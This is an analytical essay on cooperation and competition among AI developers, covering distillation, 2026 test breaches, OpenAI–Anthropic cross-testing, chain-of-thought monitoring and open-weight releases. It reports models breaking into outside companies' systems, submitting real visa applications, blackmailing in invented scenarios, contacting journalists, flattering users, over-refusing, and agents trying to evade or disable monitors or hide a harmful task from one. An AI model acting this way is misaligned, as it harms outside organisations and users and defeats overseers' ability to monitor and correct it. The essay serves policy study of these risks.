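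A developer copies a model this way by sending it many prompts and training a weaker model on the answers. Answers that include the model's reasoning are especially valuable, and companies usually hide part of that reasoning from users. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* explains why the practice is hard to detect. For example, many honest researchers ask one model to grade another's answers and explain the grade, and a copier may send the same request. A company that sees only its own customers might miss a pattern that becomes obvious when several companies compare suspicious accounts.

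The Forum presents distillation as a safety problem because the new model can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. Meserole added that once a developer releases such a model openly, anyone can misuse it. The danger depends on what safeguards the new developer adds and how capable its model would have been without copying. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities. According to Bloomberg, however, the American companies had not shown how much of China's progress depends on distillation.

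The companies also have an obvious commercial motive. Bloomberg's source said US officials put the cost to American laboratories at billions of dollars in profit a year. Most Chinese developers release their models' weights, so customers can run the models cheaply instead of paying for Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* described the joint effort as a way for the companies "to protect their commercial edge". A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that the announcement accusing the Chinese developers also had a political use, because it defended American export controls on AI chips.

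The companies' rules suggest that competition matters a good deal to them. According to Bloomberg's article, they sometimes let outside developers use distillation to build products that don't compete with their own. If safety were their only concern, they would base permission on the new model's safeguards, even for competitors.

Sharing these warnings can still improve safety, because the cheap imitations they help block also lack safeguards. Companies therefore have both a commercial and a safety motive to share them, which may explain why they were willing to cooperate. If someone fails to copy OpenAI's model but succeeds in copying Google's, OpenAI still faces a cheaper competitor, so it gains from warning Google. A company gets much less commercial benefit from telling a rival how to make the rival's chatbot refuse dangerous requests.

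It is less clear that preventing copying would slow a race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, what matters is the gap between the two leading developers. If both are American, stopping a Chinese company in third place from catching up doesn't change that gap. Preventing copying could, however, leave the profits from AI in fewer hands, which Bostrom considered a disadvantage of secrecy.

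Even this cooperation remained limited in April, partly because the companies weren't sure how much competition law allowed them to share.

### The test breaches of 2026

Several models broke into the systems of outside organisations during security tests in 2026. The developers had meant to keep the tests separate from the real internet. Four of them had signed the Forum's agreement more than a year earlier, and these dates show how information about the breaches spread:

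| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The first of three breaches by Anthropic's models |
| May | A breach by a Google model |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts checking its test records and stops all its cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies its three breaches |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular, the contractor involved in its tests, and the affected organisations |
| Late July | Irregular informs Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta |
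| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its breaches publicly |
| 5 August | Meta discloses a breach |
| September | Google confirms the breach from May |

Anthropic provided the dates of its review and notifications, and Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest breach to April. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) gives the date of Meta's disclosure. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports Irregular's statement that a single problem affected tests for all four developers.

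Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew what had happened. Anthropic discovered the April breach on 24 July, at least 12 weeks after it occurred, then took three days to tell Irregular and six to tell the public. An agreement between companies could not have made Anthropic share the incident before discovering it.

If Anthropic or Irregular had noticed the April breach at once and warned the other developers, Google might have corrected or postponed its test in May. Anthropic could also have prevented some of its own later breaches. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the three breaches to between April and July. The most useful change would therefore have been to check test records promptly and require that any unexpected contact with an outside system be reported to every developer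 using the same contractor.

There is fairly good evidence that disclosure by a competitor can help a company find its own breaches. Fortune reported that Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had just revealed that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic found its three breaches a day after it started looking. It learned of OpenAI's announcement from the news, though a private message might have worked just as well if someone had sent one.

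One set of private warnings is on record. Irregular says it told all four developers in late July, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed that Irregular had alerted the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*. Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed. Anthropic's notice on 27 July may have led Irregular to check its other customers, although the public dates don't establish this.

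No public evidence shows that any developer warned another directly or used the Forum, though they may have done so in confidence. It is also unclear whether the agreement covers such a case. A contractor's faulty test setup is not obviously a weakness in a model or an attack on one, but a model's ability to break into a real company's systems seems to be a capability of concern.

Irregular is not a member of the Forum, yet it was better placed than any of its customers to see that the same problem affected several companies. Developers could learn about such problems sooner if they allowed shared contractors to send warnings through the Forum, or required them to do so by contract. Otherwise, a contractor that works for four competitors may worry about breaking its promise of confidentiality to each of them.

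Google's public confirmation came about seven weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. The delay probably did little to expose other developers to the same fault, since Irregular had already informed them and said in early August that no problems remained open. But in the meantime, outsiders did not know the full number of companies affected. Private warnings can help competitors fix a problem without giving customers, regulators or independent researchers the information they need to judge it.

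### Proposals for better channels

Security specialists were already asking for more sharing when the breaches came to light. In July 2026, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues published *AI Security Priorities*, which ranks priorities based on the views of more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. The team first interviewed senior specialists to find possible priorities. Fourteen people then refined and scored the most promising ones at a workshop, and seven others judged how difficult each would be to carry out.

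Information and incident sharing ranked second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. It ranked sixth for cost-effectiveness, a score that combines a proposal's importance with the effort it needs and how much others are already doing. The lower rank makes sense, because companies can publish a collection of security tools, which ranked first for cost-effectiveness, without having to persuade competitors and governments to trust each other.

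Only 14 people scored importance, so inviting a slightly different group could have changed the order. The ranking also records expert opinion and does not measure how many attacks sharing prevents. Three of the authors work at Irregular, including two of its founders. They disclosed that the company could profit from several of the recommendations, such as more testing and auditing, but sharing was not among the examples they gave. Independent reviewers at RAND, the research institute that employed several of the other authors, checked whether these interests had influenced the results.

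Even with better voluntary sharing, the public would still depend on what companies choose to disclose. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that people learned of the recent incidents through developers, the breached companies, independent researchers and government testers, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. GovAI also says those laws don't reliably lead to independent investigations.

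The US government began to demand faster disclosure in October. Anthropic had just revealed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, although the government had not yet settled how they should do so. A few days later, the Force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary advice on preparing for incidents and responding to them.

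Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international trial on 28 October in which countries would agree on common categories of incident and then work out how to exchange information securely, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. He compared it to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. He pointed out that governments and businesses that use AI models encounter failures the models' developers may never see. The Forum's agreement leaves these users out, so a hospital that notices a dangerous fault in one company's model cannot use the agreement to warn the other five.

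## Testing each other's models and publishing safety research

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, looking for faults the developer might have missed. Both companies published their results on 27 August.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tested

The companies gave each other fairly little special access. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how each company tested the other's models through the public API, the interface that software developers pay to use. Each company relaxed some outer safety filters that would have interfered with the tests, but all the models were already on sale.

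Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI keeps that reasoning private, so Anthropic had to leave out any test that depends on reading it.

Anthropic looked for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong), whistleblowing, attempts at self-preservation, help with crimes, and the ability to undermine human oversight. OpenAI (2025) checked whether Claude put its developer's instructions above a user's, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts, or schemed (secretly worked against the people it was supposed to serve).

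Much of Anthropic's testing was automated. A version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals played the user and invented the situation, starting from 250 short prompts. Another copy of Claude then scored the conversations, usually without being told which model was being tested. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

| Test | Tester | Result |
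|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | About 4% of conversations for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
| Blackmail in an invented scenario | Anthropic | 9% of attempts for o3, 1% for o4-mini |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Perfect scores for Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 |
| Hard factual questions without web search | OpenAI | Claude models declined up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini declined fewer but made up more |

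Neither company's models were clearly safer. Anthropic found no model "egregiously misaligned", and it judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well behaved overall as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. When their instructions encouraged it, they gave detailed help with bombs, drugs and terrorist attacks, often after a simple direct request. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy. In long conversations with a simulated user who seemed delusional, models often suggested getting help at first but later encouraged the delusion. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most.

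OpenAI found that Claude was very good at following the right instructions but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In one jailbreak test, however, Claude matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

Both companies warned against precise comparisons, and the test conditions support that warning. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and OpenAI's models had to use tools through plain text instead of their normal mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of conversations, which Anthropic blamed almost entirely on its own setup. In another test, models had to complete an ordinary task while hiding a harmful one from a monitor. Claude succeeded more often, but the software discarded the OpenAI models' reasoning between turns, which may have made them less able to do the work.

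Other tests put the testing company's own models at a disadvantage. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions reused prompts that human testers had found by attacking OpenAI's models. Claude did better than o3 on this test, but nobody had spent the same effort looking for prompts that worked on Claude. Anthropic had likewise designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems, and then had to change them for o3 and o4-mini.

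The ranking also depended on the method. Anthropic ran a second automatic tester 50 times on each model and let it choose how to attack. In these tests, o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models.

### What each company learned

Neither report names a dangerous fault that the developer's own tests had missed. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems OpenAI was already working on. It also found value in the more unusual scenarios, including those on whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. Anthropic said it had learned of limitations in its models, particularly in robustness and following instructions, but did not say which of them were new to it.

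Whistleblowing is probably the best example of what a competitor's test can add. Anthropic had already reported that Claude sometimes contacted outsiders about apparent wrongdoing by its users. The exercise showed that OpenAI's models occasionally did too. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 ran a city's water supply during a drought and emailed journalists after executives tried to restore extra water to luxury hotels. Anthropic's tester had pushed the model to act on its own and planted a list of press contacts, so the simulation is weak evidence of how often this would happen in real use. But it gave OpenAI evidence of a behaviour that its usual tests did not focus on.

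Both companies said that their next models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, were better. The exercise may have contributed little to any improvement, since both models came out in August, within weeks of the tests.

Anthropic was grateful for the exercise but expected such projects to remain a small part of its testing, because they take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. It thought publishing test materials would help more developers for less effort. That is probably right for routine tests. But a company that runs a published test on its own model can withhold a bad result, which is harder to do when a competitor runs the test and has agreed to publish the findings.

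### The second agreement that may not exist

Soon after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

In September 2026 several outlets reported on a second, legally binding agreement, following The Information's original report, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to a summary in 华尔街见闻, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the companies and their lawyers discussed the terms earlier in the year. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would promise not to keep the other's data.

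The reports disagree about what happened next. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described the negotiations as ongoing. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan relied on a podcast's summary, which is weak evidence, but the word "neared" in the original headline fits a stalled deal better than an ongoing negotiation. None of these reports says the companies signed anything.

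Google took no part in the 2025 exercise, and none of the reports mentions it as a party to the second agreement, but it has been involved in other safety talks. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been working with Anthropic and DeepMind on safety for several weeks, without giving details. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies also planned a joint standards body.

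Elon Musk proposed a much broader exchange that month, in which xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies would test each other's models before release, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. He acknowledged that his rivals had not agreed. Ehsan reports that Suleyman, by then at Microsoft, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

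Testing before release would be more useful, because a developer could fix a fault before the public encountered it, but it would also show competitors what the developer was about to release. Ehsan adds a legal objection. If a rival has warned a company in writing and the company releases the model anyway, the warning becomes evidence against it in court. A company can avoid creating such evidence by staying out of the tests, though the same legal risk gives a company that does take part a strong reason to fix the fault.

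The risk that a tester would copy the model is a weaker objection, at least for models already on sale, because any customer willing to break the terms of use could also copy them. The promise not to keep data would reduce this risk somewhat, but the risk is more serious if testers can read a model's private reasoning.

### A joint recommendation on written reasoning

Researchers at rival companies have also publicly agreed on a practice without giving each other access to anything. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended that developers monitor their models' written reasoning. Of the 41 authors, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and one at Meta. They included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The authors signed as researchers and did not commit their employers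 to anything.

Current models often need to write out intermediate steps, called a **chain of thought**, to solve a hard problem. A person or another model can read those steps and may notice a plan to cheat or cause harm before the model acts. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how well this monitoring works for each model, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

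*Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety* calls the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning fragile because ordinary development could destroy it. A developer that penalises a model for writing about cheating may teach it to cheat without writing about it. Some newer designs also move more of a model's reasoning into internal calculations that nobody can read. These designs might make models faster or more capable, so a company that keeps its models readable could fall behind a rival that doesn't. Askell and colleagues described the same collective action problem for safety standards.

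*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using another model to rate whether a human could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning includes the steps needed to reach the answer. It advises developers not to train models to raise these ratings, since a model could learn to write reasoning that scores well without becoming easier to monitor. The ratings don't account for a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

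By autumn 2026, developers were reporting more about monitoring, but much of what they reported was discouraging. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) covers what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease" in monitorability and could do many more tasks without any written reasoning. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, although the company still found the model's reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

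Davies and Bearman want every developer to report on the same five things:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and the relevant details of the model's design
- how easily a human can follow the reasoning
- how faithfully it reflects what the model actually computed
- what share of harmful actions the monitor misses
- how much better the monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone

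For the last of these, if a monitor caught 60% of harmful actions without the reasoning and 90% with it, the reasoning would raise the detection rate by 30 percentage points. No company reports all five, but at least one company has reported each, so none of them seems impractical. But the companies mostly use their own private tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the results or compare companies.

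These figures matter in practice because OpenAI said that its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, if it had been switched on. In October 2026 OpenAI also described testing its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents in which agents tried to evade or disable them, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

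The joint paper may have encouraged some of this reporting, but it didn't stop monitorability from getting worse. OpenAI knew about the decline when it released Astra. It may have weighed the problem, as the paper asked, and decided other considerations mattered more. Davies and Bearman conclude that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to protect the practice. They still think shared reporting would help, because a company may be more willing to accept the tradeoffs of keeping its models readable if it can see that its competitors are doing the same.

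### Why some safety research stays unpublished

Nobody outside the companies knows how much safety research they withhold. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that companies do a significant fraction of the work on testing models' behaviour internally and publish it late or not at all. They say this slows the spread of ideas and leaves blind spots.

Companies probably leave safety research unpublished largely for mundane reasons. Turning an internal result into a paper takes time that the same researchers could spend on the next model, and small improvements may not seem worth writing up. Some results are also dangerous to publish, such as a jailbreak that still works.

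A company that publishes an alarming result about its own model may also get worse press than a company that never ran the test. Anthropic attracted a lot of hostile coverage in 2025 after it reported that Claude would resort to blackmail in an invented scenario. Some readers thought the coverage was unfair to the one company being open, while others thought Anthropic had presented Claude's reporting of wrongdoing as a feature. Testing competitors' models reduces the harm to the company's reputation because it can show that other companies' models have the same problem. For example, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also blackmailed people in some of Anthropic's tests.

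Safety research can also have commercial value. A method that stops an agent from deleting a customer's files makes the agent easier to sell, so a company may want to keep the method secret for the same reason that DeepMind delays "strategic" papers.

A more speculative explanation is that companies deliberately withhold safety research, perhaps to look safer than their rivals or to be the only ones ready for a strict new rule. The case rests largely on incentives and on remarks by a few current and former employees, and even people who take it seriously accept that ordinary reasons probably account for most unpublished work. Critics have replied that customers have little reason to pay one supplier for lowering the risk of a global catastrophe, since nearly all the benefit goes to other people. That objection is good for the most extreme risks but less convincing for a fault such as an agent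 using computing power without permission, which costs the customer money and may be an early sign of something worse. Another reply is that work on supervising very capable models often makes those models more useful, which gives companies a simpler reason to keep it private.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 (Stein-Perlman, 2024, *IAPS*). But it found few or none on deliberately building misaligned models to study them, the safety of multiple interacting AI systems, or designs that are safe from the start. It expected companies to have little incentive to do more research on these subjects.

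In the comments, the researcher Arthur Conmy said that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on how models work internally. Someone who worked on the study replied that they had searched only for certain words in titles and for papers linked from company websites. Ryan Greenblatt objected to counting papers at all, because a count ignores how much each one matters. A gap in a company's published work may mean that it kept the research private or never did it.

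### Whether safety knowledge comes apart from capability knowledge

Competitors could cooperate much more easily if they could share safety knowledge without also sharing capability knowledge. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask when countries such as the United States and China can do this. They worry that joint safety research could make everyone's models more powerful, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or let someone do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The first three worries apply to companies in much the same way.

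In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Some AI safety methods can likewise be described separately from the model, but others are part of how a developer builds it.

**Evaluation methods** are mostly in the first group. Anthropic could publish its blackmail scenarios and its hidden-task test without saying how it trained Claude. A rival would learn what to look for and perhaps which faults Anthropic has seen in its own models. It could also use the harder tasks to measure and improve its agents, but the gain would be modest. Tests of whether a model can help someone build biological or nuclear weapons are harder to share, because the questions and correct answers may contain sensitive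 information. Companies can share the procedure and the overall score while keeping the questions secret, but then a rival can't run the test itself.

It is harder to decide whether to share research on **interpretability**, the study of what happens inside a model. A general technique reveals little if researchers demonstrate it on an open-weight model. But detailed results from a company's best closed model could reveal how the company designed it, and an explanation of why a model fails may suggest how to make a better one. Sharing a model's written reasoning raises the same difficulty. Davies and Bearman point out that other developers could train their own models on raw reasoning, so they propose showing it to qualified third parties rather than to everyone.

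Training methods usually reveal the most to competitors. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, a tuning method that began partly as safety research and then helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. A newer example comes from the 2025 exercise, in which OpenAI's reasoning models tended to do best on the safety tests. OpenAI credited reasoning with improving both safety and general ability, so it couldn't fully explain how it trained such a model to behave well without also helping a competitor build one.

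Even so, a company can share some advice about training with almost no commercial harm to itself. A developer can warn others not to penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning without revealing how it trains the model to reason. The risk of publishing depends at least as much on the amount of detail as on the subject, so "safety research" is too broad a category for a rule about what to publish. A company could also abuse the overlap between safety research and commercially sensitive work to withhold an embarrassing result.

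Bucknall and colleagues consider verification methods and shared protocols among the most suitable areas for cooperation. Verification means checking whether someone is keeping an agreement, and protocols are common procedures for safety work. Neither requires a developer to teach its rivals how to build a stronger model. Verification could be especially valuable between competing companies, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model restraint lasts only if a firm can detect cheating fairly quickly. Researchers can develop the checking method together, but using it on a closed model may still require showing someone the model's design. Companies will probably be more willing to show it to an independent inspector than to a competitor.

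## Releasing model weights to everyone

A developer that publishes a model's weights lets everyone, including competitors and criminals, inspect the model. Developers can also release more or less than the weights.

### Degrees of release

Developers can release a model in at least four ways:

| Form of release | What outsiders can check | What they can adapt | Who can stop misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
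| Hosted service | The model's answers to their prompts | Its instructions, plus any tuning the developer offers | The developer, by blocking users or changing the model |
| Weights for approved applicants | The calculations behind an answer | Most of its behaviour, through further training | The developer, until someone leaks a copy |
| Weights for everyone | The calculations behind an answer | Most of its behaviour, through further training | Nobody, if people run their copies privately |
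| Weights, training data and code | The calculations and what the model learned from | Everything, including the original training | Nobody, if people run their copies privately |

A hosted service is enough for many safety tests, including most of those that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models. But the developer can change or withdraw the model at any time, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a test. Researchers with the weights can keep the same version for years. Without the training data, they still can't easily tell whether the model solved a test problem or had seen the answer in training.

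The data and code add less for a criminal, because the weights alone are enough to run the model in private and weaken its safeguards. A licence can forbid harmful uses, and a company with lawyers will probably comply, but a criminal has little reason to.

Developers who publish weights have become less likely to also publish their training data. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Models with disclosed training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. That year, for the first time, people downloaded models without disclosed data more often than models that met the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

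Part of the fall comes from a change in what people download. Before late 2022, about three quarters of downloads were of small models such as BERT, which mostly classify text or convert it into numbers. Chatbot developers have more reason to hide their data, since disclosure could help competitors and invite copyright lawsuits. The detailed information on data sources covers only 2,875 of the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads, so less popular models may follow a different trend.

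### GPT-2 and the first attempt to hold back weights

OpenAI published the weights of its first language model, GPT-1. In February 2019 it released only a small version of its successor, GPT-2, because it feared people would use the full model for harmful purposes such as influence campaigns (Björkegren, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, 2026). It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

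It is hard to tell whether the delay helped. It may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. The delay also kept a model of GPT-2's size from the public only until August, when two Brown University researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own, about three months before OpenAI released the original.

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 and its later flagship models private, and much of the industry did the same. Björkegren notes that some observers suggested a commercial motive, because companies became secretive around the time their models became economically useful.

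Meta tried a compromise with its Llama model on 24 February 2023, offering the weights only to approved researchers and officials. Someone leaked them to the public a week later. Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down, but in July it let anyone download the next version, Llama 2. Approving each applicant gives a developer fairly weak control over weights, because a single recipient can pass them on to everyone.

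### Gemma beside Gemini

Google keeps its Gemini models closed but releases the weights of Gemma, a family of smaller models built from the same research. Gemma 4 came out in April 2026 in four sizes. The smallest can run on a phone, and the largest, with 31 billion parameters, fits on one high-end Nvidia chip. In June Google added a 12-billion-parameter version for laptops (Lacombe and Martins, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, 2026).

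Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the models. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026) called this a significant shift from earlier Gemma releases, which came with Google's own, more restrictive terms.

Google said in its *Gemma 4* announcement that developers had asked for fewer restrictions and that the licence gives them complete control over their data, infrastructure and models. It also wrote that "building the future of AI requires a collaborative approach", which is close to what Suleyman said in 2016. But Gemma is mainly an example of openness without collaboration. Although Google worked with Yale University on a cancer-research model, most users download the finished weights and have no say in how Google develops the next version.

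Google also has commercial reasons for the policy. It described Gemma as a complement to Gemini and encouraged developers to run large projects on Google Cloud, which charges for computing power. This fits one of Bostrom's explanations for openness, that a company can profit by giving away something that makes its paid products more valuable.

Demis Hassabis has given a safety reason for keeping the strongest models closed. In an Axios interview, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he called Google a "huge proponent of open science and open source" but worried that bad actors could repurpose the technology. According to a listener's summary of an earlier interview, *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind the podcast*, he suggested that companies might release only models about a year behind the frontier, and said DeepMind was already doing roughly this with Gemma.

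Delaying the release of a model's weights by a year gives researchers and governments time to learn what the model can do before criminals get a copy. But the delay protects the public only if other developers also wait, and several Chinese companies release the weights of much stronger models than Google's Gemma.

Developers had downloaded Gemma more than 400 million times by April 2026, and *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reported in August that the total had passed one billion. The total is probably a poor measure of the number of users, because raw counts can include software that downloads the same model repeatedly. Longpre and colleagues, who counted at most one download of a model per user per day, found only 2.2 billion downloads of all models on Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025.

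### What other developers release

Several of Google's American competitors have a similar mixed policy. The table gives scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests. The scores date from late May 2026, before Meta released Muse Glimmer.

| Developer | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 2025): 150.0 | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025): 140.8 |
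| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026): 156.6 | Gemma 4 31B (April 2026): no score |
| Meta | Muse Spark (April 2026): 155.1 | Muse Glimmer (August 2026): no score |
| Moonshot | None in this comparison | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026): 151.6 |
| Z.ai | None in this comparison | GLM-5 (February 2026): 146.6 |

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, a useful model, two days before it launched GPT-5, whose weights it kept private. GPT-5 scored nine points higher, and Epoch estimates that it took about 13 times as much computing power to train, though Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

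Meta changed its policy more noticeably. It was the leading American advocate of open weights in the years after Llama 2, but it released Muse Spark only as a service. In August 2026, however, it released Muse Glimmer with open weights, according to the Hindustan Times, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for lower American barriers to open models.

Chinese companies now release most of the strongest open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and the GLM series from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Some Chinese companies release the weights of only some of their models. Alibaba, for example, releases the weights of some Qwen models and sells access to others. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic most of its recent growth.

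The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. The model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Its safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison. But it seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than the other Chinese open models CAISI had tested.

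American companies use these models widely. According to a congressional report from November, summarised in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), 60% of American usage on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to different models. Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor programming tool, built its own model on top of Kimi K2.5.

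The OpenRouter figure is a poor estimate of the whole market. It leaves out companies that run models on their own computers, which would make open models look less popular than they are. But Longpre and colleagues also warn that OpenRouter has a limited set of users and overrepresents models that people can't easily get elsewhere.

### The case for publishing weights

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has become one of the most vocal supporters of open weights in Washington. Earlier in 2026, he signed a letter with Microsoft, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urging the government to avoid "premature restrictions", according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. The Trump administration supports open weights because they give start-ups cheaper and more dependable options. The Business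 Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar argument about costs in December, according to Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models than if they all rent from a few developers. Huang's commercial interest doesn't make his arguments wrong, and people without that interest make some of the same ones.

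One benefit of releasing weights is that outsiders can scrutinize the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that certain kinds of safety research, including some of AISI's own, need access to the weights. When the weights are public, researchers can do that work without a contract that might let the developer delay or block the results.

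Open weights also increase price competition. One of AISI's long cyberattack simulations cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, though V4-Pro was less capable in that simulation. Björkegren cites two studies that found open models cost 70–90% less than closed models of equal ability.

Supporters also expect open weights to make power less concentrated. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that a variety of adaptable models makes it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information. Download data from Hugging Face offer some support for the wider argument. Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads before late 2022. Among models created in the year to August 2025, those from people with no listed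 organisation accounted for 33.8% of downloads, those from Chinese developers for 17.1% and those from American developers for 15.8%.

But many of the small developers in these figures adapt models that a large company trained. They can change what a model does, but they depend on companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek or Google to release the next one. A company can stop releasing its best weights at any time, as Meta did when it kept Muse Spark closed.

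Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more.

### The case against publishing weights

A developer can't undo a release. AISI says a developer's controls on a closed model, such as monitoring requests and repairing failed safeguards, are "lost permanently" once the weights are public. Someone with the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

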